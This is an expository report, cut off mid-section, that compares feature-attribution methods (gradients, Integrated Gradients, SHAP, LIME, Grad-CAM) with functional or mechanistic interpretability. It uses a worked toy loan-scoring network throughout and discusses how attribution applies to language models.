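# Functional Interpretability and Feature Attribution: Two Ways of Explaining What a Neural Network Does

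## Two questions about a model's behaviour

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers adjusted during training, so the rules its programmers wrote explain very little of what it does. Researchers explain networks in two main ways. *Feature attribution* scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output. *Functional interpretability* describes the rule by which a component inside the network turns what it receives into what it passes on, and explains how such components combine.

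Suppose a bank uses a network to screen loan applications, and the network refuses someone. The applicant wants to know which entries on the form led to the refusal. Attribution answers that question by assigning each entry a share of the responsibility, perhaps some to the debts, some to the missed payments, and none to the years in the current job. The bank's engineers may instead want to know what the parts of the network compute from any form. They would want to find a problem before a regulator did, such as a part that combines postcode and first name into a fairly good guess at ethnicity.

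### Inside a small network

Mathematically, a network is a function: numbers go in and numbers come out. It consists of layers, and each layer consists of *neurons*. The formula for one neuron, as *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) gives it ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), is

f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A neuron multiplies each number xᵢ it receives by a *weight* wᵢ, adds the products and a constant b, and puts the sum through a fixed function σ, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation* for a given input. Each layer passes its results to the next. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the input. Language models also contain *attention heads*, which compute how much information each position in a text draws from each earlier position. Neurons and attention heads are *components*,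 internal parts that researchers can study individually.

An invented loan network with two neurons is enough to show both kinds of explanation. Its inputs are an applicant's debt d, as a multiple of yearly income, the number m of payments missed in the past year, and the number y of years in the current job. One neuron computes a "burden", the other a "tenure", and the output combines them:

- burden = max(0, 2d + m − 2)
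- tenure = max(0, y − 3)
- score = 1 − burden + tenure

The bank lends if the score is above zero.

| Applicant | d | m | y | Burden | Tenure | Score | Gradient for d, m, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 (refuse) | −2, −1, 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 (lend) | 0, 0, 1 |

The last column holds the *gradient*, the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradients are among the simplest attributions. For applicant A, the gradients for debt and missed payments are nonzero, and the gradient for the job is zero. For applicant B, only the job has a nonzero gradient, although the two neurons follow the same rules in both cases.

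Years in the job could have changed the decision on A, even though its attribution is zero. Had A spent six years there, the tenure neuron would have produced 3, the score would have been 1, and the bank would have lent the money. The gradient misses this because it covers only small changes, so many attribution methods compare the input with a reference input instead. The neuron rules make the effect easy to see, but only because this network has just two neurons, both already named. A large language model has billions of weights and no such names, so the work consists of finding out that a neuron computes something like "burden".

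### One output, or every input

An explanation of A's refusal is *local* because it concerns one output, while the rule for the burden neuron is *global* because it holds for every applicant. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats this difference in scope as one of the main divisions among explanation methods. It also associates "explainability" with why a system gave an output and "interpretability" with how it works inside, though many other researchers use the two words interchangeably.

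Attribution explains a model's behaviour in terms of the parts of its input, while functional interpretability explains it in terms of the parts of the network. This difference is firmer than the one between local and global explanations, which matches the two approaches only roughly. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that SHAP, a widely used attribution method, can provide both local and global explanations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that most current methods for tracing a language model's internal computation explain how it produced one specific token (a word or a piece of a word), so an account of what components do can also be local.

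A third candidate is a full record of A's application passing through the network, with every weight and activation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that such a record already explains the output, however complicated it is, and that the only problem is that people cannot understand it. On their account, interpretation turns one explanation into another that people understand better. In their example of a network that classifies breast tissue, a doctor might keep only the part of the explanation that bears on one patient. Some philosophers reply that an account nobody understands explains nothing. Erasmus and colleagues answer that whether people understand an explanation is a fact about the audience rather than the explanation, since an engineer may follow one that a radiologist does not.

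Whichever side of that argument is right, feature attribution and functional interpretability both lose information by shortening the full record. The resulting explanation may be easy to follow but wrong.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the model does, and *plausible* if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing), argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. "Too much debt" will sound right to a loan officer, even if the network relied on the postcode, because loan officers often refuse people for debt. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible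 but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible one, because the judge will act on it.

Asking people whether an explanation helps them also fails to show whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the highlights would look sensible only when the answer was correct, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached any answer.

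So how could anyone test for faithfulness? Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions beneath the tests that researchers had used up to then:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

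None of these assumptions is safe. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs may carry out radically different computations, which contradicts the first. The small loan network violates the third, because a single missed payment takes no points off an applicant without debts but takes one point off an applicant who owes one and a half times a year's income. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the third assumption themselves. They expect every method to fail some test of strict faithfulness, because an explanation that simplifies a model must differ from it somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

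That proposal has not produced an agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers use several indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" causes much confusion between the two literatures. In ordinary machine learning, and in the phrase "feature attribution", a feature is a part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table. In research on the insides of networks, it is something the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image. This report calls the first an *input feature* and the second an *internal feature*. In the loan network, debt is an input feature. The burden that the first neuron computes from debt and missed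 payments is an internal feature, and it does not appear on the application form.

The second meaning is still ambiguous, because researchers use "feature" for two different things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish them with two terms from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* is the thing inside the network that carries the information, such as a neuron. The *content* is what the information is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An internal feature, as defined above, is the content, and the vehicle is a component.

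Vehicles need not be single neurons. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on image networks, shows one neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and suggests from such cases that neurons may be the wrong units. Researchers have since also looked for internal features in combinations of neurons. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word "feature" applied to individual neurons, directions in a layer's activation space and nodes of larger subnetworks, and traces this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

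### What the approaches call themselves

"Feature attribution" has a fairly stable meaning, but "functional interpretability" is used in contradictory ways. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial, uses "functional understanding" for the study of a model's behaviour from outside, without looking at its inner workings. That is nearly the opposite of the sense defined above. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) uses functional interpretation to mean finding the concepts by which a network relates input to output, and contrasts this with the study of mechanisms. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) follows neuroscience and reserves the functional level for the goal of the system as a whole.

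Most research on what components compute is called *mechanistic interpretability*. Function and mechanism are more closely related than some of these contrasts imply. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Describing a mechanism in that sense requires saying what its parts do.

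"Mechanistic" is also ambiguous. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count four uses. The strictest covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any research that looks at a network's internals. The other two are social. The label can mean work from the community that grew up around AI safety, or it can mean interpretability research in general. Some later authors have tried to narrow the term again. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires, among other things, that explanations be causal and falsifiable. Barez and colleagues ask that a study engage with the model's internals and intervene on them, for example by removing a component to see what changes (an *ablation*).

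Functional interpretability is closest to the strict sense. The looser sense also includes studies that detect information in a network without showing how the network uses it. For example, a researcher might successfully train a small classifier to predict an applicant's age from the loan network's activations, even if no later part of the network uses age. This result describes the network's internals but does not show what any component computes.

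### A short history

Davies and Khakzar (2024) write in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that attribution and mechanistic interpretability began at about the same time, shortly after modern deep learning itself. Some researchers introduced the *saliency map*, an attribution shown as highlighted pixels in an image or words in a text, while others examined what individual neurons in image networks responded to. Barez and colleagues go back further, to work from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton showed that the neurons of a small network can come to encode interpretable properties. These dates do not quite fit Sawant and Krejčí's history of the field, in which attribution came first and mechanistic interpretability arose in response to its limits.

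In 2017, *Feature Visualization* identified "two major threads" in the field: attribution, and generating images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network to learn what that part responds to. The article added that some authors had used the name "feature visualization" for attribution. A loose sequel, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), criticised the study of such methods in isolation and began to combine them.

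Attribution received most of the attention in those years. Davies and Khakzar connect this with the tasks of the time, when most networks classified inputs and the natural question was why a particular input had received its label. Doubts about saliency maps then accumulated. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he coined it to distinguish the study of *circuits* (groups of connected components that carry out a computation together) from saliency methods.

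In 2021 this group turned from images to language. Language researchers had been relating behaviour to particular neurons and layers since about 2016, and had argued at length over whether attention patterns explain anything. Some of them complained, with reason, that the newcomers were rediscovering their methods. The models had also changed. A large language model learns from general text before anyone gives it a particular task, so it became more pressing to ask what the model had learned than why it chose one label.

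Publication counts lag behind this shift. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that the number of works on "interpretable machine learning" in the Web of Science database rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024, while a search for mechanistic interpretability together with machine learning returned 23 for 2024. The second figure is surely an undercount, since much of that research appeared on blogs and forums that the database does not cover.

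### Where the two approaches part

Davies and Khakzar regard the approaches as complementary. In a hospital, for instance, the reason for a particular output matters even when the network is well understood in general. Barez and colleagues give attribution a smaller role. They think it is useful for debugging and the early stages of an audit, but insufficient on its own when someone needs an explanation of the internal computation. They also grant that mechanistic work is resource-intensive, often incomplete and does not guarantee control over a model. The distinction between the approaches is not entirely firm, because the calculations that score a pixel can also score a neuron.

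The remaining disagreements are about what an explanation should be able to do. Would the explanation change if someone replaced the loan network's weights with random numbers? It should if it depends on what the network learned. Does knowing why the network refused A, or what the burden neuron computes, help anyone predict its decision about another applicant? Two attribution methods may score A's application differently, and two researchers may divide the same network into different components. In each case, is one of the two the only correct answer? An auditor who suspects that the network is inferring ethnicity needs to know which approach would reveal this, especially if the developer had tried to hide it. The applicant, the regulator and the bank's engineers each have to judge how much trust an explanation justifies.

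## Explaining an output by scoring its inputs

The first argument for feature attribution is that it directly answers the refused applicant's question. Even an accurate description of the burden neuron would leave the applicant to work out how it affected their own case.

Attribution also takes little compute. The simplest method needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed a more careful method, Integrated Gradients, which usually needs 20 to 300 such pairs of passes.

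Some methods, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, do not require the network's weights. The user only sends inputs to the model and records the outputs, so a consumer group could examine the bank's system by submitting test applications. Research on components requires the network's activations, and Barez and colleagues note that these are often unavailable for deployed models.

Attribution has also found faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours, because a flaw in the architecture made the network treat atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds alike. In another network, which classified questions by the type of answer they called for, the name "charles" had come to trigger a prediction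 of a yes/no answer. In both cases a person had to notice that the scores looked odd, but did not have to study individual neurons.

The last argument is that some attribution methods provably satisfy *axioms*, which are stated conditions that a fair division of credit should meet. How much this matters depends on what the methods calculate.

### Gradients

The gradient score of input i is

aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

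where f is the network's output and xᵢ is the value of the input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, explain it as a local approximation: close to the given input, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, and the gradient supplies the weights. For a colour image, the original recipe takes the largest absolute gradient among a pixel's red, green and blue values and displays the results as a saliency map.

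Applicant A's gradient of −2, −1 and 0 does not show how much of the refusal to assign to the debt. *Gradient times input* multiplies each rate of change by the value of the input:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

A's inputs were 1.5, 2 and 1, so the products are −3, −2 and 0, which add up to −5. But A's loan score is −2, and a form full of zeros would score 1, so A's entries together changed the score by −3, not −5. The products are guaranteed to add up to the actual change only if the network is linear.

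Both methods also fail where the output levels off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so the input gets almost no credit for a rise it accounts for entirely.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by measuring the gradient along a whole path rather than only at its end. The user chooses a *baseline* x′, a reference input such as a black image or a form full of zeros, and then:

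1. moves from the baseline to the actual input in small steps along a straight line, changing all inputs together;
2. calculates the gradient at each step;
3. averages these gradients for each input;
4. multiplies each average by the amount by which that input changed.

As the steps become infinitely small, the result approaches

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

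For A, with a baseline of zeros, the burden neuron stays at zero for the first 40% of the path because 2d + m has not yet reached 2. The gradient for debt is 0 there and −2 afterwards, so it averages −1.2. Multiplying by A's debt of 1.5 gives −1.8. The same steps give −1.2 for the missed payments and 0 for the job. The total is −3, which equals the difference between A's score and the baseline's.

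This property is called *completeness*:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the gradients along a path gives the total change. In practice the steps have a finite size, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the sum and take more steps if it doesn't match that change.

*Linearity* means that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two functions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of the two functions' attributions. The loan score is 1 − burden + tenure, so A's attributions equal those for tenure minus those for burden. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods with both properties can still do no better than random guessing at some tasks.

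Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find a satisfactory experimental test. If they changed the highest-scoring pixels and the output dropped, the cause could be that the method had found the right pixels or that the network had never seen such a strange image in training. One of their axioms, *implementation invariance*, requires two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same attributions. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this means attributions must ignore all aspects of a network's specific implementation.

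Scores that satisfy the axiom cannot distinguish a network with a burden neuron from one that reaches the same decisions in a completely different way. This is good for the applicant, since the reasons for a refusal should not depend on the bank's choice of architecture, but it is a deliberate limitation for the engineer.

The axioms alone allow more than one method, because many paths lead from a baseline to an input and each gives a complete set of scores. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Averaging over several paths allows other solutions, including Shapley values.

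### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. For attribution, the players are the inputs and the proceeds are the output. The user starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over all possible orders.

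For A, with a baseline of zeros, debt lowers the score from 1 to 0 if it comes before the missed payments, and from 1 to −2 if it comes after them. Its Shapley value is the average of −1 and −3, which is −2. Missed payments contribute 0 when they come before debt and −2 when they come after it, so their value is −1. The job gets 0. These values equal the gradient only by coincidence. They differ slightly from the −1.8 and −1.2 of Integrated Gradients, though both sets add up to −3. Sundararajan and colleagues, discussing a similar case, call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

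In general,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The number of inputs is n, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies completeness, linearity and two other conditions: interchangeable inputs get equal scores, and an input that never changes the output gets zero. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, carried the result over to machine learning. They considered all explanations of the form

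g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods had this form. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values match the model's output exactly, give absent inputs nothing, and are *consistent*. Consistency means that if someone alters a model so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall.

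The proof leaves open what it means for an input to be "absent". A loan network cannot run on a form with no entry for debt. Lundberg and Lee's answer, *SHAP*, averages over the data:

v(S) = E[ f(z) | z_S = x_S ]

When only some inputs are known, SHAP defines the model's output as the average over all cases that share the known values. SHAP scores therefore explain how one output differs from the model's average output. The average over matching cases is hard to calculate, and the usual software fills in the unknown inputs as if they were independent of the known ones.

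That shortcut can change the result. Suppose postcode is correlated with debt, but the network ignores postcode. Under the original definition, knowing the postcode changes the expected score, so postcode receives some of the credit. If the software fills in values independently, postcode correctly receives zero, but the network has to process combinations of values that no real applicant has. Researchers have argued for both versions. Sarpong and Commey recommend the independent version as the default for tabular data, and say that anyone who reports a Shapley value should state which version they used.

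The number of sets S doubles with every additional input, so an exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 inputs. Some kinds of model allow shortcuts. For example, TreeSHAP quickly calculates exact values for collections of decision trees. Users rely on sampling for models without such a shortcut.

### LIME and Grad-CAM

LIME, which dates from 2016, explains one output by fitting a simple model around it. For a text, the user removes words at random, records the model's output for each altered version, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from the words that remain. The weights in that sum are the scores. For an image, LIME works with patches of pixels and replaces each "absent" patch with an average of its surroundings. It chooses g, a sum of the form that Lundberg and Lee studied, to minimise

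Σ π(z) × [ f(x_z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here z records which parts of the input are present, and x_z is the altered input. The function π(z) gives more weight to altered inputs close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises explanations with many terms.

Kernel SHAP solves the same regression without the penalty and with a particular weighting:

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where k is the number of parts present and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of n. Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting makes the scores equal to Shapley values. LIME's own weighting is a reasonable guess about which versions count as close, and its scores can violate completeness or consistency.

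Grad-CAM works differently. Its developers designed it for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. In the last convolutional layer, each filter k produces a grid of activations Aᵏ that shows how strongly it responds in each region. Grad-CAM weights every grid by the average gradient of the class score f_c over the grid's cells, adds the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero:

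wₖ = average of ∂f_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ over all cells (i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

Software then stretches the map to the size of the image. The stretched map shows roughly which regions supported a class. It leaves out regions that counted against the class, and its values do not add up to the change in the output. It also depends on activations inside the network, so two networks with identical outputs may have different maps.

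### What the baseline changes

All of the scores so far come from comparing A's application with a form full of zeros. The bank could instead compare A with the successful applicant B, who had five years in the job.

| Method | Baseline | Debt | Missed payments | Job | Sum | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Zeros (implied) | −3 | −2 | 0 | −5 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients | Zeros | −1.8 | −1.2 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
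| Shapley values | Zeros | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients | Applicant B | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Shapley values | Applicant B | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −5 | −5 |

The job's score goes from zero to the largest, although neither the network nor the application has changed. Compared with someone who has just started a job, A loses no points for having been in the job for a year. Compared with B, A lacks the two points that the tenure neuron contributed. Both answers are correct, and a bank that wanted to draw attention away from the job could choose the zeros for the comparison.

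Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed because people who blame something implicitly imagine its absence. They recommend a neutral baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, however much the network relies on it, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image. They consider dependence on the baseline a flaw only if researchers fail to state the baseline or present their scores as the only possible ones.

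### Two functions with the same scores

Stating the baseline does not solve every problem, because the scores may still hide how the inputs combine. Consider two tiny networks:

AND(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

OR(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

Let x₁ = 1 stand for heavy debts, x₂ = 1 for missed payments, and an output of 1 for a refusal. A bank that uses AND refuses only applicants with both problems, while a bank that uses OR refuses applicants with either. An applicant with both problems has the input (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0).

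| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither problem | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one problem | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both problems | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α, so their sum is 2α. For AND, the gradient for each input is 0 in the first half of the path and 1 in the second. For OR, it is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. Each input's average gradient is therefore 0.5 for both functions. For Shapley values, the input that comes first adds 0 to AND and the one that comes second adds 1. For OR, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so every Shapley value is also 0.5.

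The attributions in this example also satisfy linearity. AND and OR add up to x₁ + x₂, for which each input's attribution is 1, the sum of its 0.5 for AND and 0.5 for OR.

An applicant who receives the scores 0.5 and 0.5 cannot tell whether paying off the debts would help, because it would reverse the refusal at the AND bank but not at the OR bank. Any method that satisfies completeness and gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs has this problem. The two inputs are interchangeable in both functions, and both outputs rise by 1, so such a method must return 0.5 and 0.5 for each function.

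The gradient distinguishes AND from OR but does not identify either function. The sum x₁ + x₂ has the same gradient as AND, and the zeros for OR make it seem that neither debts nor missed payments contributed to the refusal. LIME's scores depend on the weighting. If all four combinations of inputs count equally and there is no penalty, LIME also gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both functions. As the weighting concentrates on versions close to the original, the scores approach 1 and 1 for AND, and 0 and 0 for OR.

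Someone who can query the model has an easy remedy: remove one input and see what happens. A more systematic approach is to score pairs of inputs. The *interaction* of two inputs is what they contribute jointly beyond their separate effects:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

This equals 1 for AND and −1 for OR. Scoring every combination is difficult because there are so many, with 1,000 inputs forming 499,500 pairs as well as larger groups. *SPEX* (2025) reports that methods that score inputs one at a time can handle many inputs but miss interactions, while earlier methods for interactions can handle only small numbers of inputs. The SPEX algorithm avoids this trade-off by assuming that only a few combinations matter. According to its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), it was the first robust method for scoring interactions to reach about 1,000 inputs.

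Interaction scores recover some of the information that single scores lose, but a list of them is still far from describing the function. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in their original paper that they had not addressed interactions between inputs "or the logic employed by the network".

### Attribution for language models

A loan network produces one number for each application. A language model produces its answer token by token, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. "The output" can then mean several things. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning for such models until the user specifies five things:

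- the number to explain, such as a token's probability or its *logit* (the raw score from which the model calculates the probability);
- what to keep fixed during the calculation;
- the output to explain, such as one token or the whole answer;
- the process by which the model generates text;
- the parts of the input that can receive a score.

Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". If the user scores every earlier token, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If the user keeps the French words fixed and scores only the prompt, the credit goes to "black". Both results are correct, but a user who wants to know which English word "noir" came from needs the second.

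The difference matters when someone is investigating why a model made up a fact in a summary. They may see high scores on the model's own earlier words and conclude that the source document had no influence. Nguyen calls this the *self-attribution fallacy*, since the scores only show which words helped to predict the next one. To test for it, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on 120 short factual questions. The model's own words received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, instructions to the model 10%, and formatting tokens 36%. When Nguyen excluded the model's own words from scoring, nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

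Nguyen also found that completeness can fail in practice. The model tested was a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the router switches between blocks, and the output jumps in ways that the gradient does not capture. With 50 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output was 121% of that change. With 200 steps, it was still 47%. Keeping the router's choices fixed reduced these gaps to 37% and 17%.

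The scores were still useful. Nguyen removed tokens either in order of their scores or in random order, and the score order did better for 91% of the targets. How well the scores did was only weakly related to the size of the completeness gap. This somewhat weakens the argument from axioms, since a method may fail an axiom and still pick out the right words. The evidence comes from one attribution method and mostly from one small model that gave answers of at most 16 tokens, so the percentages may be quite different for long documents.

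Other recent methods make different choices about what to score:

- *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores the influence of every earlier token on each generated token, including tokens that the model wrote itself. It then averages the results over pairs of sentences to show how one sentence influenced another.
- *TokenShapley* (2025) assigns Shapley values to individual tokens in the text that a model draws on for its answer. It avoids random sampling by using a second model that looks up similar passages. The values are exact for that second model, so they explain the language model only to the extent that the two agree.
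- *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores sentences without access to the model's internals. Its test gives the model only the high-scoring sentences, then only the others, and measures how well each new answer supports the original one. The gap between the two results should be large. But a model may write a plausible answer from memory even without the important sentences, which limits what the test can show.

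Nguyen argues that many of these methods are not really competitors. *Inseq* and *Captum*, two software toolkits, typically explain the next token and can score the model's own words. *ContextCite* explains a complete answer and scores only the sources in the prompt. Comparing their scores would therefore reveal little about which is better.

Attribution's modest computing needs are less of an advantage for large language models than for a loan network. Sarpong and Commey consider Integrated Gradients too computationally demanding to be practical for a model with a trillion parameters, and they treat attribution for large language models as an open problem. But their literature search ended in April 2025, before most of the methods above appeared.

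### A checklist for reporting scores

Sarpong and Commey's main conclusion is that every attribution method depends on assumptions. In July 2026 they proposed a checklist of ten items to report when publishing attribution scores. The right-hand column below follows their example of a model that predicts whether borrowers will default.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. The model and the output to explain | A collection of decision trees; the probability of default for one borrower |
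| 2. What counts as an input feature, and any processing before display | 14 columns of a table |
| 3. The baseline | 1,000 samples from the training data |
| 4. What it means for an input to be absent | Filling in its value independently of the others |
| 5. The path or the method of sampling | TreeSHAP's exact calculation |
| 6. Which axioms the method satisfies | Completeness, linearity, consistency and four others |
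| 7. The approximation error and any randomness | None, because the calculation is exact |
| 8. Whether scores change when someone randomises the model or its training labels | They change almost completely |
| 9. Measures of faithfulness and stability | A small error in predicting how the output responds to noise in the inputs |
| 10. Known weaknesses that apply | Income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated (0.71) |

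The example shows how short such a report can be, but it does not quite meet the checklist. Item 9 calls for at least one measure of stability (how much the scores change when the input changes slightly), and the example includes only a measure of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, and no professional body has adopted it as a standard.

The checklist was written for models that give a single output. For a language model, users would also need to state what they kept fixed and how the model generated its text, two of Nguyen's choices that the checklist does not list separately. Even a report that included all of this would give the AND bank and the OR bank the same two scores. Telling the banks apart requires further queries or a look at what the network computes.

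## Explaining a component by the function it computes

Anyone who could read the formulas of the AND bank and the OR bank could tell at once whether paying off the debts would help. Researchers in functional interpretability look for similar descriptions of networks that have far too many numbers to read directly. Chris Olah compares this work to recovering a program's logic from its compiled binary. In his analogy, the weights correspond to the binary, the activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or a direction in a layer's activations to a variable.

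### The argument from safety

Kästner and Crook (2024) make the philosophical case for this approach in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that systems in use meet inputs nobody tested, and that there are usually too many possible inputs to test them all. Judging whether a system is safe therefore requires some way to anticipate what it will do with new inputs. Kästner and Crook think this takes an account of the system's *functional organisation*, meaning how its components work together to produce its behaviour. Methods such as LIME answer narrower questions, and applying many of them one by one yields a set of unconnected facts.

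Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when they stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as important would be correct, but would not explain why the model relied on it more than on the fruit. The researchers also found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing about these neurons makes the mistake easy to explain and lets people expect it with other words and objects. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine the same weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

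A tester who thought to put labels on fruit would have found the problem without looking inside the network. The functional account makes such luck unnecessary, because researchers can use what they learn about the neurons to decide which tests to run. They can also use it to decide where to intervene, and Kästner and Crook count this control over a system as a second benefit. They point to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system should understand its relevant capacities and limitations and be able to intervene in its operation. An overseer could perhaps gain that understanding through testing alone, so the article supports their argument only if testing falls short.

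Kästner and Crook consider attribution and the functional approach complementary. They accept that functional work is more demanding and may only be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

### Two halves of a functional role

A component's *functional role* consists of what makes it activate and what its activation does. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a description may cover either part but should preferably cover both. In the loan network, the burden neuron activates when 2d + m exceeds 2, and each unit of its activation takes one point off the score. An engineer who knew only when the neuron activates could not tell whether the bank penalises or rewards debt, and knowing only its effect would not reveal what lowers the score.

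The halves can also give different impressions of the same component. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". An automatically generated description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name.

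Sharkey and colleagues divide the research into three steps: splitting the network into components, proposing a description of each, and testing the descriptions. They complain that researchers have often treated proposed descriptions as conclusions without testing them.

### What makes a component activate

The simplest method is to run the network on a large collection of inputs and find the ones that activate the component most strongly. A person or another AI model then works out what these inputs have in common. This often produces a convincing answer whether or not there is anything to find. Sharkey and colleagues note that even arbitrarily chosen directions in a network's activations tend to get plausible descriptions. The answer also depends on the choice of data. In one experiment with the language model BERT, people gave the same direction very different meanings when the examples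 came from different datasets.

The examples show only a correlation. If most of the bank's heavily indebted applicants lived in one district, the strongest examples for the burden neuron would share a postcode. An engineer might then conclude that the neuron responds to postcodes, although the network never receives them.

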